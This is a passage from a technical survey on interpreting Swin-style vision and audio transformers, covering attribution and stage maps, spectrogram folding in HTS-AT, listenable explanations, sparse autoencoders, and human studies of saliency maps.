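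A map can cover the right object without ranking pixels by their effect on the prediction. The MVTec photographs come with outlines of the defects, so maps can be scored on their overlap with the defects as well as on deletion. Rollout on ViT overlapped with the defects more than any other map (0.244, where 1 is a perfect match) but had the worst deletion score of the four usual maps. For Swin, RISE overlapped with the defects more than Grad-CAM did (0.162 against 0.102) but scored worse on deletion.

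### Attribution methods adapted to Swin

*Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information* (Nguyen, Lee and Kim, 2023) extends rollout across patch merging by averaging the matrix rows of the four tokens that merge. At the end, the method sums each column over all the final tokens, because Swin's classifier averages those tokens. To make the map specific to a class, it multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and keeps only positive results, following an earlier method by Chefer and colleagues.

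The method highlighted only the four corners of the image when applied to Swin without further changes. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the values in the corner tokens varied more widely than those in other tokens. The method had not accounted for layer normalisation, which evens out such differences. They therefore divided each token's column in the attention matrix by that token's standard deviation, which removed the false highlights in the corners.

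The correction also improved the results of a deletion test on ImageNet. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, the correction lowered average accuracy from 43.2% to 37.8%, and including one more layer in the calculation lowered it to 36.0%. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 62.1% with the correction and to 66.9% with the extra layer, as expected if those pixels matter less. The corrected maps therefore contain information about which pixels influence the prediction. However, the calculation covers only the last layers and treats each token entering them as if it still belonged to its own patch.

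The corner tokens also show how norm maps can mislead. A token with $C$ channels, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has a squared length of $C(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, so tokens with a large standard deviation are long. A norm map of the same layer would be bright in the corners, but the normalisation that follows would remove this difference in length.

Tran, Lahiani and colleagues (2024), in *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features*, changed the network instead of the method. They replaced every linear transformation in Swin with a B-cos transformation. For an input $x$ and a weight vector $w$ of length 1, this computes

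$$\lVert x\rVert\,\lvert\cos(x,w)\rvert^{B}\,\text{sgn}\big(\cos(x,w)\big)$$

where $\cos(x,w)$ is the cosine of the angle between them. With $B=2$, an input at 60 degrees to the weights gives a quarter of the maximum response, where a linear layer would give half. Training therefore favours weights that point in the same direction as common inputs, and the researchers expected such weights to match recognisable patterns.

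Tran and colleagues still found it unclear how to display window attention, so they also built versions whose last block uses ordinary attention over the whole grid, and drew the maps from that block. On images of colorectal tissue, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 92.5 for the B-cos version and 89.8 for the matching Swin. On white blood cells, the scores were 53.3 and 49.1. Pathologists judged the B-cos maps more plausible because the maps highlighted nuclei and other parts of cells, which is evidence that they agree with medical knowledge. The study did not test whether changing the highlighted nuclei would change the prediction. The method also requires a new network, so its maps cannot explain an existing Swin.

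### Claims that need an intervention

To check whether a cell of Swin's last grid added 0.4 to the "dog" score, it is enough to compute $w_c\cdot x_i/49$ from the cell's normalised token. Other claims about influence require changing something and measuring the result.

| Claim | What to change | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The dog's head affected the prediction. | The head in the photograph, with at least two different fills | The same change to other regions of equal size |
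| The content of a stage 3 cell affected the prediction. | That cell's token, before running the remaining layers | The same change to other cells |
| Bright cells in a stage map matter more than dim ones. | Groups of bright cells, across many photographs | Equally large groups of dim and randomly chosen cells |
| The network used a concept stored as a direction across channels. | The tokens' values along that direction only | Equally large changes along random directions |

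To test a norm map from stage 3 of Swin-Tiny, a researcher could replace each of the 20 brightest of its 196 tokens with the average token at that position in other photographs, then run the rest of the network and record how far the class score falls. Average tokens are safer replacements than zeros, which later layers may never have received during training.

The network may still depend on the content of those cells even if the score barely falls, because attention may already have copied that content to other cells. A sharp fall shows that the cells' content mattered, but that content may have come from a different part of the photograph. Only changing the photograph itself can show which part.

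## What changes when the input is a spectrogram

Moving part of a spectrogram can turn it into a different sound, whereas a dog moved to another part of a photograph is still a dog. People used to interpreting photographs can therefore misread stage maps of audio.

### Axes, harmonics and overlapping sounds

Both axes of a photograph measure distance, but as Chen and colleagues point out, a spectrogram has time on one axis and frequency on the other. A photograph of a dog still looks normal when flipped from left to right, but flipping a spectrogram this way gives the recording played backwards. Moving a pattern sideways in a spectrogram changes only when the sound occurs, while moving it upwards raises its frequencies and makes it a different sound.

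Take a note with its lowest frequency at 200 hertz and overtones at 400 and 600. When the same instrument plays a note at 300 hertz, the overtones are at 600 and 900. A common formula for the mel scale is

$$m(f)=2595\,\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

If we slide the picture of the first note up this scale until its lowest line reaches 300 hertz, the other two lines land at about 522 and 744 hertz. These are not whole multiples of 300, so the shifted picture does not match the instrument's higher note.

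This matters for networks based on Swin, which use the same weights at every height of the picture. Chen and colleagues' code for HTS-AT uses no absolute position embedding by default, so two patches with the same values start as identical tokens, whether they lie in the low or the high bands. The network still gets information about absolute frequency because it rescales each mel band separately before cutting the patches, and its last layer has different weights for the lower and upper halves of the bands. But a bright cell in an early map may reflect a shape, such as a rising tone, more than its pitch.

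A single sound can fill several separate rows of a spectrogram, whereas a dog in a photograph usually forms one connected region. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020) found that the ideal input for a speech recogniser's neurons that respond to the vowel in "cat" had high energy around both 700 and 1,900 hertz. A reader who sees two bright stripes at these frequencies could easily mistake them for two sounds.

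Objects in a photograph hide what is behind them, whereas sounds add up. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the complex values of two sounds in one cell of a spectrogram, the energy of the mixture is

$$|X_1+X_2|^2=|X_1|^2+|X_2|^2+2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(X_1\overline{X_2}\big)$$

For unrelated sounds, the last term averages out over many cells. Two equally loud sounds then give 3 decibels more than either alone, but a sound with a tenth of the other's energy adds only 0.4 decibels. So a quiet sound can almost vanish from a log-mel spectrogram, and a bright cell may come from either sound or both.

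### How HTS-AT folds a clip into a square

A ten-second clip enters HTS-AT as an array of 1,024 time slices by 64 mel bands. Chen and colleagues cut it into four windows of 256 slices, or 2.56 seconds each. Their code stacks the windows vertically into a 256-by-256 square. The first 64 rows hold the first quarter of the clip, the next 64 hold the second, and so on. The vertical axis therefore shows frequency within each 64-row strip and time from one strip to the next.

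The network keeps this layout through all four stages. Unfolding a stage map means cutting it into its four strips and placing them side by side.

| Stage | Stage output | Rows per strip | Unfolded map (frequency × time) | Each cell covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 × 64 × 96 | 16 | 16 × 256 | 4 bands, 40 ms |
| 2 | 32 × 32 × 192 | 8 | 8 × 128 | 8 bands, 80 ms |
| 3 | 16 × 16 × 384 | 4 | 4 × 64 | 16 bands, 160 ms |
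| 4 | 8 × 8 × 768 | 2 | 2 × 32 | 32 bands, 320 ms |

These are the sizes before patch merging. In the code, each of the first three groups of blocks ends with a merge, so its forward hook has to go on the last block instead of the whole group.

For a map with $H$ rows and $H$ columns, the cell in row $r$ and column $c$, counting from zero, moves to frequency row $f$ and time column $t$:

$$f=r \bmod \frac{H}{4},\qquad t=H\left\lfloor\frac{r}{H/4}\right\rfloor+c$$

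Suppose the stage 3 map has a bright cell in row 9 and column 3. After unfolding, the cell is in frequency row 1 and time column 35, so it covers the second-lowest quarter of the mel bands from 5.60 to 5.76 seconds. Someone who read the folded map as an ordinary spectrogram would instead place it near the middle of the frequency range, about 1.9 seconds into the clip.

A folded map can also show patterns that are not in the sound. A steady low hum may produce one bright line in each strip, and the four evenly spaced lines look like harmonics. Even after unfolding, the stage 4 map has only two frequency rows. If the mel bands extend to 16,000 hertz, half the sampling rate, the rows only separate frequencies below about 2,700 hertz from those above it.

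Folding also affects which tokens exchange information. Chen and colleagues write that the attention windows in the first layer do not join slices that are far apart in time, but this is true only of the regular windows, because each strip is exactly two windows high. In the second block, their code shifts the windows by 4 tokens and does not mask the borders between strips, so some windows contain the 16 highest bands of one quarter and the 16 lowest bands of the next, 2.56 seconds later. In stage 3, every regular window covers two strips.

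The end of one strip and the start of the next are adjacent in time but lie at opposite edges of the square. Their tokens cannot attend directly to each other until stage 4, where one window covers the whole grid. If a long siren seems to break at 2.56, 5.12 or 7.68 seconds, the folding may be the cause.

The exact times of the strip borders depend on the version. The paper pads about 1,000 slices with 24 empty ones, but the code stretches a short array to 1,024, which puts the borders of a ten-second clip at multiples of 2.5 seconds. Adding a beep to a quiet recording is a simple way to check the unfolding. If the beep produces a bright spot in the unfolded stage 4 map, moving the beep one strip later should move the spot eight columns to the right.

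### A map trained to show when sounds occur

HTS-AT unfolds its last grid to 2 by 32 cells before it classifies the clip. The token-semantic module then slides a filter over the grid that covers both frequency rows and three time columns. For each of the 527 classes in AudioSet, this gives one value per time column. If $m_{ct}$ is the value for class $c$ at column $t$, the class score $s_c$ and probability $p_c$ are

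$$s_c=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{t=1}^{32}m_{ct},\qquad p_c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_c}}$$

The values $m_{ct}$ form the event presence map. The paper gives the map's length as 1,024 time steps, but the code produces them by stretching the 32 columns, so the map cannot locate a sound in time more precisely than about a third of a second.

The AudioSet labels used in training list the sounds in each clip but not when they occur. To test whether the map still gets the times right, Chen and colleagues used DESED, a set of 692 ten-second clips labelled with the start and end times of ten kinds of household sound. The event-based F1 score counts an event as found only if its predicted times are close to the labelled ones. HTS-AT averaged 48.4, and PANN, a convolutional network, averaged 35.1. An ensemble of HTS-ATs reached 50.7, while the best competition entry in the comparison reached 52.4 with extra training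 data.

The results varied widely by sound. HTS-AT scored 60.3 for frying and 67.7 for cats, while PANN scored 9.3 and 36.3. But PANN scored higher for speech, at 69.7 to HTS-AT's 46.8.

The event presence map has a defined relation to each class score, and its timing has been tested against labelled times. The module that produces it also raised HTS-AT's mean average precision on AudioSet, a measure of how well it ranks clips for each class, from 0.440 to 0.453. Someone could also unfold a norm map of the last stage to look for the moment of a bark, but training does not connect a token's norm with any particular sound, and there seems to be no published test of such a map against labelled times.

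Even this map can show a high probability for a sound that gets a low score for the whole clip. The code converts each $m_{ct}$ to a probability for display, but it computes the clip's score by averaging the raw values and then converting the average. Suppose one column has a value of 4 for "dog" and the other 31 have −4. The map then shows a 98% probability of a dog at that moment, while the clip as a whole gets 2%. For a clip with one short bark to score high, training has to make that one value very large or raise the other columns too, which would blur the bark in time. Attention in stage 4 makes this blurring possible because it connects all parts of the clip.

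### A transformer for coughs and breathing

*COVID-19 Detection from Respiratory Sounds with Hierarchical Spectrogram Transformers* (Aytekin, Dalmaz and colleagues, 2022) avoids folding by resizing each log-mel spectrogram to 224 × 224. The model's stage outputs have the same sizes as Swin-Tiny's, from 56 × 56 × 96 to 7 × 7 × 768. Readers can interpret the axes directly, but the time scale depends on the recording's length. One column of the last grid covers 1.4 seconds of a ten-second recording and 0.3 seconds of a two-second one.

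The model's AUC for distinguishing people with COVID-19 from healthy people without symptoms was 0.97 for both coughs and breathing, and 0.83 for coughs from another dataset. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person.

Aytekin and colleagues plotted 55 recordings in two dimensions at each stage using t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar vectors close together. The two groups of people became more distinct from stage to stage. This is more direct evidence of a progression than a row of stage maps, because each point represents a recording with a known label. But the researchers did not measure the separation or include an untrained network for comparison.

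Aytekin and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for correctly classified recordings and summarised each group by the first principal component of its maps. For breathing, the COVID-19 component emphasised frequencies around 2,000 to 3,000 hertz, and the healthy one frequencies as low as 1,000 to 2,000 hertz. They link this to an earlier finding that breathing sounds rise in frequency as the disease develops.

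The grid is barely fine enough to show such a distinction. If the maps have seven rows and the mel axis reaches 11,025 hertz, half the sampling rate, one row covers about 870 to 1,640 hertz and the next covers 1,640 to 2,800. The groups would then differ by roughly one row. The PCA summary is also harder to interpret. Standard PCA subtracts the average map first, so its first component shows where the maps within a group vary most, which may not be where they are brightest.

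The difference could also come from the input. In Aytekin and colleagues' sample spectrograms, the breathing of people with COVID-19 already has relatively more energy at high frequencies. They call for larger groups of patients and further evaluation of Grad-CAM. Filtering out the highlighted frequencies and measuring how the prediction changes would test their interpretation more directly.

### Starting from ImageNet weights

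Both HTS-AT and the COVID-19 model can start from weights trained on ImageNet photographs. HTS-AT folds its 1,024 × 64 spectrogram into a 256 × 256 input, so the weights of a Swin for images of that size fit directly.

| Model and task | Measure | Without ImageNet weights | With ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTS-AT, AudioSet | Mean average precision | 0.453 | 0.471 |
| AST, AudioSet | Mean average precision | 0.366 | 0.459 |
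| COVID-19 model, coughs | F1 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| COVID-19 model, breathing | F1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The two rows for the COVID-19 model compare patients with healthy people who had no symptoms. The model had fewer than 300 recordings for each of these tasks before augmentation, so it had little chance to learn useful features from sound alone. HTS-AT trained on two million clips and gained much less. AST's large gain on the same clips shows that the benefit depends on the architecture as well as the amount of data.

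A map from an audio model that started from ImageNet weights may show features learned from photographs, so a control with random weights is not enough. The researcher should also draw the map from a copy that has the ImageNet weights but no training on sound. If that map closely resembles the one from the trained model, the trained model's map provides little evidence that the network learned anything about audio.

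### Why zero need not mean silence

Setting a cell to zero can make a recording louder. HTS-AT's code limits the energy $E$ in each mel band to at least $10^{-10}$ and converts it to decibels:

$$L=10\,\log_{10}\max(E,10^{-10})$$

Silence therefore has the value −100, while zero stands for an energy of 1, ten billion times the minimum. So a deletion test that sets log-mel cells to zero inserts loud noise. Masks that multiply the values, as in RISE, cause a similar problem, because halving −40 gives −20, which is a hundred times the energy.

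The code then rescales each mel band:

$$z_k=\gamma_k\,\frac{L_k-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_k$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the band's mean and variance in the training data, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are learned numbers. If $\beta_k$ is near zero, setting $z_k$ to zero gives the band roughly its average level, not silence. This is a usable fill, especially since training blanks random strips of time and frequency at the same point in processing.

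To produce silence, the researcher should set $L$ to −100 before this rescaling or remove the sound from the recording. A completely silent rectangle in a noisy recording is also unusual, so a second test should fill the gap with background noise.

Tests that alter the input can support a map as well as refute it. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (2018), Becker, Ackermann and colleagues drew relevance maps for networks that recognise spoken digits and the speaker's gender. They used the maps to hypothesise which features the networks relied on, then manipulated those features in the input and confirmed that the networks relied heavily on them.

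### Explanations that people can hear

Most people cannot tell what a highlighted region of a spectrogram sounds like. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, therefore developed L-MAC, which turns an explanation back into audio. A second network, the decoder, reads the classifier's four deepest representations and produces a mask $M$ for the recording's spectrogram. The audible explanation is

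$$x_{\text{explanation}}=\text{ISTFT}\big((M\odot X)\,e^{j\phi}\big)$$

where $X$ is the magnitude of the original spectrogram, $\phi$ is its phase, and ISTFT is the operation that turns a spectrogram back into a waveform. The mask applies to the spectrogram before the mel and logarithm steps, so zero really does remove the sound in a cell. Training adjusts the decoder so that the classifier still recognises its predicted class from the part that the mask keeps, but not from the part that it removes.

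Paissan and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional classifier of environmental sounds. One test used mixtures of two recordings. The table shows how often the classifier became more confident when it received only the highlighted sound, and how much confidence it lost on average. L2I, an earlier listenable method described in *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023), builds its explanations from a dictionary of spectral patterns that add up to the sound.

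| Method | Confidence rose | Average loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 60.6% of recordings | 4.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 14.1% | 17.6% |
| L2I | 5.0% | 25.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.4% | 31.2% |

L-MAC has an advantage here because it is trained to do almost the same thing that the test measures. Another test better shows how selective the masks are. With white noise added, removing the sound that L-MAC highlighted lowered the class score by 0.33, while removing the entire recording lowered it by 0.34. L-MAC's mask had an average value of only 0.06. For Grad-CAM, the score fell by 0.28, and the average mask value was 0.18.

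In a randomisation test, L-MAC's maps soon changed while Grad-CAM's stayed practically the same, although Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' test. This does not show that L-MAC is more faithful, because its decoder was trained on the original classifier's activations, and random activations would probably disrupt its output whether or not its maps were faithful.

Fifteen listeners heard explanations of nine recordings and were told the predicted class. They rated from 0 to 100 how well each explanation matched the part of the recording corresponding to that class, taking sound quality into account. On the five new mixtures, L2I averaged 50.8, L-MAC 64.0, and a version of L-MAC with additional training for sound quality 67.2. But this last version was less faithful than the original L-MAC by one measure, as the classifier's confidence rose for only 45.9% of the recordings, compared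 with 60.6%.

*Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to CLAP, a model that matches sounds with written descriptions. The decoder also receives the text, so the same recording can have one explanation for "dog" and another for "rain". The decoder is trained to preserve the similarity between the recording and each text after masking.

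Other methods try to make a network's internal features audible. One is feature sonification, which produces a sound that strongly excites a feature, much as activation maximisation produces an image. The University of Maryland's *Audio Sonification* says this is needed because pictures work less well for networks whose inputs are not visual.

Li, Yuan and Lee (2019), in *What does a network layer hear?*, synthesised speech from the hidden layers of a speech recogniser. Noise and differences between speakers gradually disappeared from the synthesised speech in deeper layers. Measurements of speaker identity and speech quality supported what they heard. Listening to each layer can reveal a progression that a stage map would hide, but a synthesiser that has learned to produce speech may fill in details that the layer no longer contains.

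### Probes and sparse autoencoders in audio models

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 6,144 features on each of the 12 encoder layers of the speech models Whisper and HuBERT. It found no simple progression from acoustic patterns to meaning. Features that identified laughter appeared in both models as early as layer 1. In Whisper, features specialised in music were most common around layer 5, and features that distinguished speech recordings from other audio became much rarer after layer 6.

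The researchers report that more than half of the features recur when they retrain the autoencoder from a different random seed. In HuBERT, this holds for layers 10 and 12, where 70% and 51% of features recurred on a collection of recorded speech, but only 29% recurred in layer 4 and 7% in layer 1. A name for a single feature in an early layer may therefore describe one run of the autoencoder more than it describes the speech model.

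Many concepts were also spread across features. Researchers had to remove 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, to erase the spoken letter "A" almost completely. A map of any one feature would show only part of such a concept. Aparin and colleagues found stronger evidence that some features affect the output of Whisper. When they adjusted 100 features, the rate at which Whisper detected speech in recordings that had none fell from 37% to 11%, while its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%.

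*AND* (2024) described individual neurons in AST, the plain transformer for spectrograms, in words. It checked these descriptions against the recordings that excited each neuron most. Recordings for neurons described as "loud" usually had larger amplitudes. Neurons described as "high-pitched" tended to respond to higher frequencies, but this pattern was weaker.

Several recent studies apply sparse autoencoders to other parts of audio models:

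- *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the compressed representations of audio autoencoders and links them to acoustic properties such as pitch and loudness.
- *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) studies MusicGen, which generates music.
- *AR&D* (2026) examines the language-model layers of systems that answer questions about audio, and names features from the clips that represent them best.
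- *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) uses the final vectors of CLAP and another music model, and finds that one musical concept often involves several features.

None of these studies examines the stages of a hierarchical audio transformer. The work on CLAP comes closest, since some versions of CLAP use HTS-AT, but it examines a single vector for ten seconds of audio, without stages or a grid. Linear probes on HTS-AT's four stage outputs could show where pitch, loudness and the type of sound become easy to read. A probe for pitch should receive the tokens in their unfolded frequency rows, because averaging over the whole grid would discard the row in which each sound lies.

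## Do people draw correct conclusions from the maps?

Only experiments with viewers can show whether maps improve viewers' understanding of a network. Researchers have run such experiments with attribution maps and with feature visualisations, images that strongly activate one feature. None of the experiments described here used stage maps, so the results apply only partly to stage maps.

### Pointing to a feature and naming it

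Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, compared six plain vision transformers. Two had learned from class labels, two (DINOv2 and DINOv3) from images alone, and two (CLIP and SigLIP) from images with captions. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in each model's last layer, then chose the three most important for the prediction on each of 559 randomly drawn photographs.

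For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 people.

People learned something from the pictures. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median click scored 86 for the larger model trained on labels and 71 for DINOv2, the lowest of the six. Participants also agreed least about what DINOv2's features were, yet they were most confident when describing them (3.68 out of 5). A feature can therefore seem clear to people who cannot predict where it will appear next. The scores depend partly on RISE, the attribution method that supplied the "correct" locations, but a second method gave broadly the same order of models.

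The researchers also found a flaw in an older test, in which people see images that excite a channel strongly and weakly, then choose which of two new images excites it more. The researchers replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the channel. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the convolutional ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the incorrect image. The published scores of 83% and 80% are about 23 and 26 points above these new baselines, so the transformer does better by this measure.

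Earlier results need the same caution. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports 82% accuracy with synthetic images, against 50% by chance, and better results with ordinary photographs. Some of the 32-point gain over chance may come from participants eliminating the wrong answer. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021), participants predicted how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with feature visualisations, against a baseline of 60% without any visualisation.

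### Judging whether a prediction is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants to judge whether a ResNet had labelled a photograph correctly. Participants saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence. Some groups also saw a heatmap or three similar training photographs of the predicted class. One type of heatmap came from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier.

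| Additional help | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (finds the pixels that best support the prediction) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

A third of these images contained small changes designed to fool the classifier. Heatmaps did help on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Weighted by how often each kind of photograph occurs, accuracy was 84.8% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. A simple rule that accepted every prediction above a fixed confidence reached 80.8%. Participants beat that rule by about 6 to 8 points with all three kinds of heatmap, including the one made without using the classifier, so the heatmaps may have helped by directing people's attention to the main object without teaching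 them anything about the network. With or without heatmaps, participants did worse than the rule on dog breeds, which most people know less well.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister et al., 2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, hiding the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. There was no comparison group without explanations, because its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The result therefore can't show whether the heatmaps raised people's trust.

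In a second task, participants saw four predictions for the same bird, each with its Grad-CAM map, and picked the one they thought was correct. They were right 71.2% of the time when the network's first choice was correct and 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The maps were therefore least useful when the network had made a mistake. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, on which people's opinions differ greatly. This objection hardly applies to the second task, because participants only had to choose among four options.

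An automated study suggests that some maps contain little useful information for a viewer to find. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relation between concentration and correctness reversed between hospitals, so a doctor who had learned to trust heatmaps focused on the relevant area at one hospital could be misled at another.

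Visual explanations worked better in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), where a model answers questions about documents and highlights its evidence. Participants reliably told right answers from wrong ones and could often recover the correct answer from the highlighted regions alone. A reader can check highlighted text against the question, but can't tell from a bright patch on a bird which feature of the bird mattered.

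### Predicting what the network will do

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its output for a new image. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without any explanation. Some saw heatmaps while studying, and others saw either no heatmaps or uninformative ones made without the network.

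The next table gives the average accuracy over the three tests. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of an image.

| Task | No map | Uninformative map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 74.0% |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 55.6% |

In the first task, the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The heatmaps highlighted the background, which participants could easily name. In the second task, the maps helped them find details such as veins and leaf edges. None of the six kinds of heatmap helped with the foxes, where half of the predictions were wrong.

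The researchers' explanation is that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If the network tells two kinds of fox apart by their ears, a bright ear doesn't show whether the shape, size or colour matters. Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits the explanation, but the study had only three tasks, and they differed in other ways too. A map's deletion score did not predict whether it would help people.

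### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

The background in the husky task was easy to notice. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, in which users do not know what might be wrong. They trained classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the user study, 200 people rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one group about possible irrelevant cues but not the other.

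| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

By median rating, only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names beforehand, so it can test a suspected cue directly. Heatmaps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3 even without a warning. They may have made people less sure, but a rating of 3 would not keep a faulty model out of use.

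Attribution maps can also raise false alarms. In the automated tests, they often highlighted the tag even when the network did not rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can reveal unknown cues after all, but it bases this on comparing explanations from sound and faulty models, without human viewers.

When maps helped, people could usually see, name and check the relevant thing. They also had several examples with predictions, or text they could read. A published row of stage maps usually includes neither.

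### How a weak map gets a convincing reading

Selecting the example is one way. Suppose that each map has a 5% chance of looking right by accident, and an author draws maps of 20 photographs with 3 ways of reducing the channels, which gives 60 pictures. If the pictures were independent, the chance that at least one looks right would be

$$1-(1-0.05)^{60}\approx 95\%$$

The real figure would be lower because maps of the same photograph resemble each other, but readers cannot correct for selection unless they know how many pictures the author looked at. Borowski guarded against this by testing both hand-picked and randomly picked visualisations, and ordinary photographs were more informative than either kind.

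Drawing a box after seeing the map has a similar effect. A grid of 7 by 7 cells contains 784 possible rectangles, so an author can nearly always find one that encloses the bright cells and then think of a reason for its position. The red boxes in the Speech Swin-Transformer figure may have been chosen this way. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions they considered relevant to a term such as "convex mirror" before they saw any heatmaps, then ranked seven maps by how well they matched these marks. Marking the regions first stops people from fitting the box to the map, but the ranking measures how well each map agrees with their expectations, and the model may have used something else.

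Knowing the label also shapes what people see. *VITAL* (2025) notes that asking people how well a visualisation fits a given word gives away what it is supposed to show, so it also asks them to describe images in their own words. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, show why this matters for models such as CLIP, where the user asks for a heatmap by typing a word. Take a photograph of a dog and let $M_{\text{dog}}$ and $M_{\text{cat}}$ be the heatmaps for the two words. For methods that are linear in the text vector,

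$$M_{\text{cat}}=\cos\theta\,M_{\text{dog}}+M_{\text{rest}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two words' vectors and $M_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the part of "cat" that is perpendicular to "dog". The average cosine between the names of two ImageNet classes is 0.59. The map for "cat" can therefore light up the dog, and a viewer who knows only that the word was "cat" may take this as a sign that the model found one.

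Bilgiç and colleagues showed 200 participants maps of photographs that each contained at least two objects. Participants had to say which of two objects the map picked out, or neither. They learned the word that went with the map, and rated the map, only after answering. Their accuracy depended significantly on the method that produced the map, so the test could distinguish better maps from worse ones.

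In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated maps in random order without knowing which model had produced them. The random order prevents some bias, but the students rated whether the map gave enough information and whether they trusted the prediction. These ratings have no right answer, so they can't show whether the students drew correct conclusions. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) used a task with a right answer, asking 43 people to name an object from a heatmap and a masked photograph. But if the mask leaves a dog visible, people can name it whether or not the network used that region.

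### A blind test for stage maps

People who see what they expect in a Grad-CAM map are likely to do the same with a norm map of a stage, which gives them even less to check because it involves no class. The successes with huskies and leaves probably apply less well to stage maps, since those studies used maps that explained particular predictions. The sparse-autoencoder study is closer to stage maps because it shows where internal features are active, but its participants saw one feature at a time with nine examples, not all the channels of one photograph at once.

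A direct test would use raters who do not know the predicted class, the stage or whether the network was trained. For Swin-Tiny, it could work as follows:

1. Write down the claim before drawing any maps, for example: "The stage 4 norm map is brightest on the object that the network recognises."
2. Draw photographs at random from a collection in which each contains two objects, such as a dog and a bicycle. Keep those where the network predicts one of the two, and balance the predicted objects by size and position.
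3. Make norm maps of all four stages from the trained network and from several untrained copies.
4. Average every map down to 7 by 7 cells, then rescale them all in the same way. Otherwise the size of the cells would reveal the stage.
5. Show each rater a photograph beside one of its maps, without an overlay or a caption. Ask which object the map picks out, or neither, and how confident the rater is. No rater should see the same photograph twice.
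6. Score the answers against the network's prediction, and only then reveal which maps came from which stage and network.

The score for the untrained copies shows how often raters pick the predicted object because of its contrast or shape. If raters are right 70% of the time with trained stage 4 maps and 68% with untrained ones, the claim has almost no support. A third set, in which each map comes from a different photograph, would show how often raters choose the right object without using the map.

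Averaging removes detail from the early-stage maps, so a second round should show each map on its own grid. It should use new raters, who may guess the stage but still do not know whether the network was trained.

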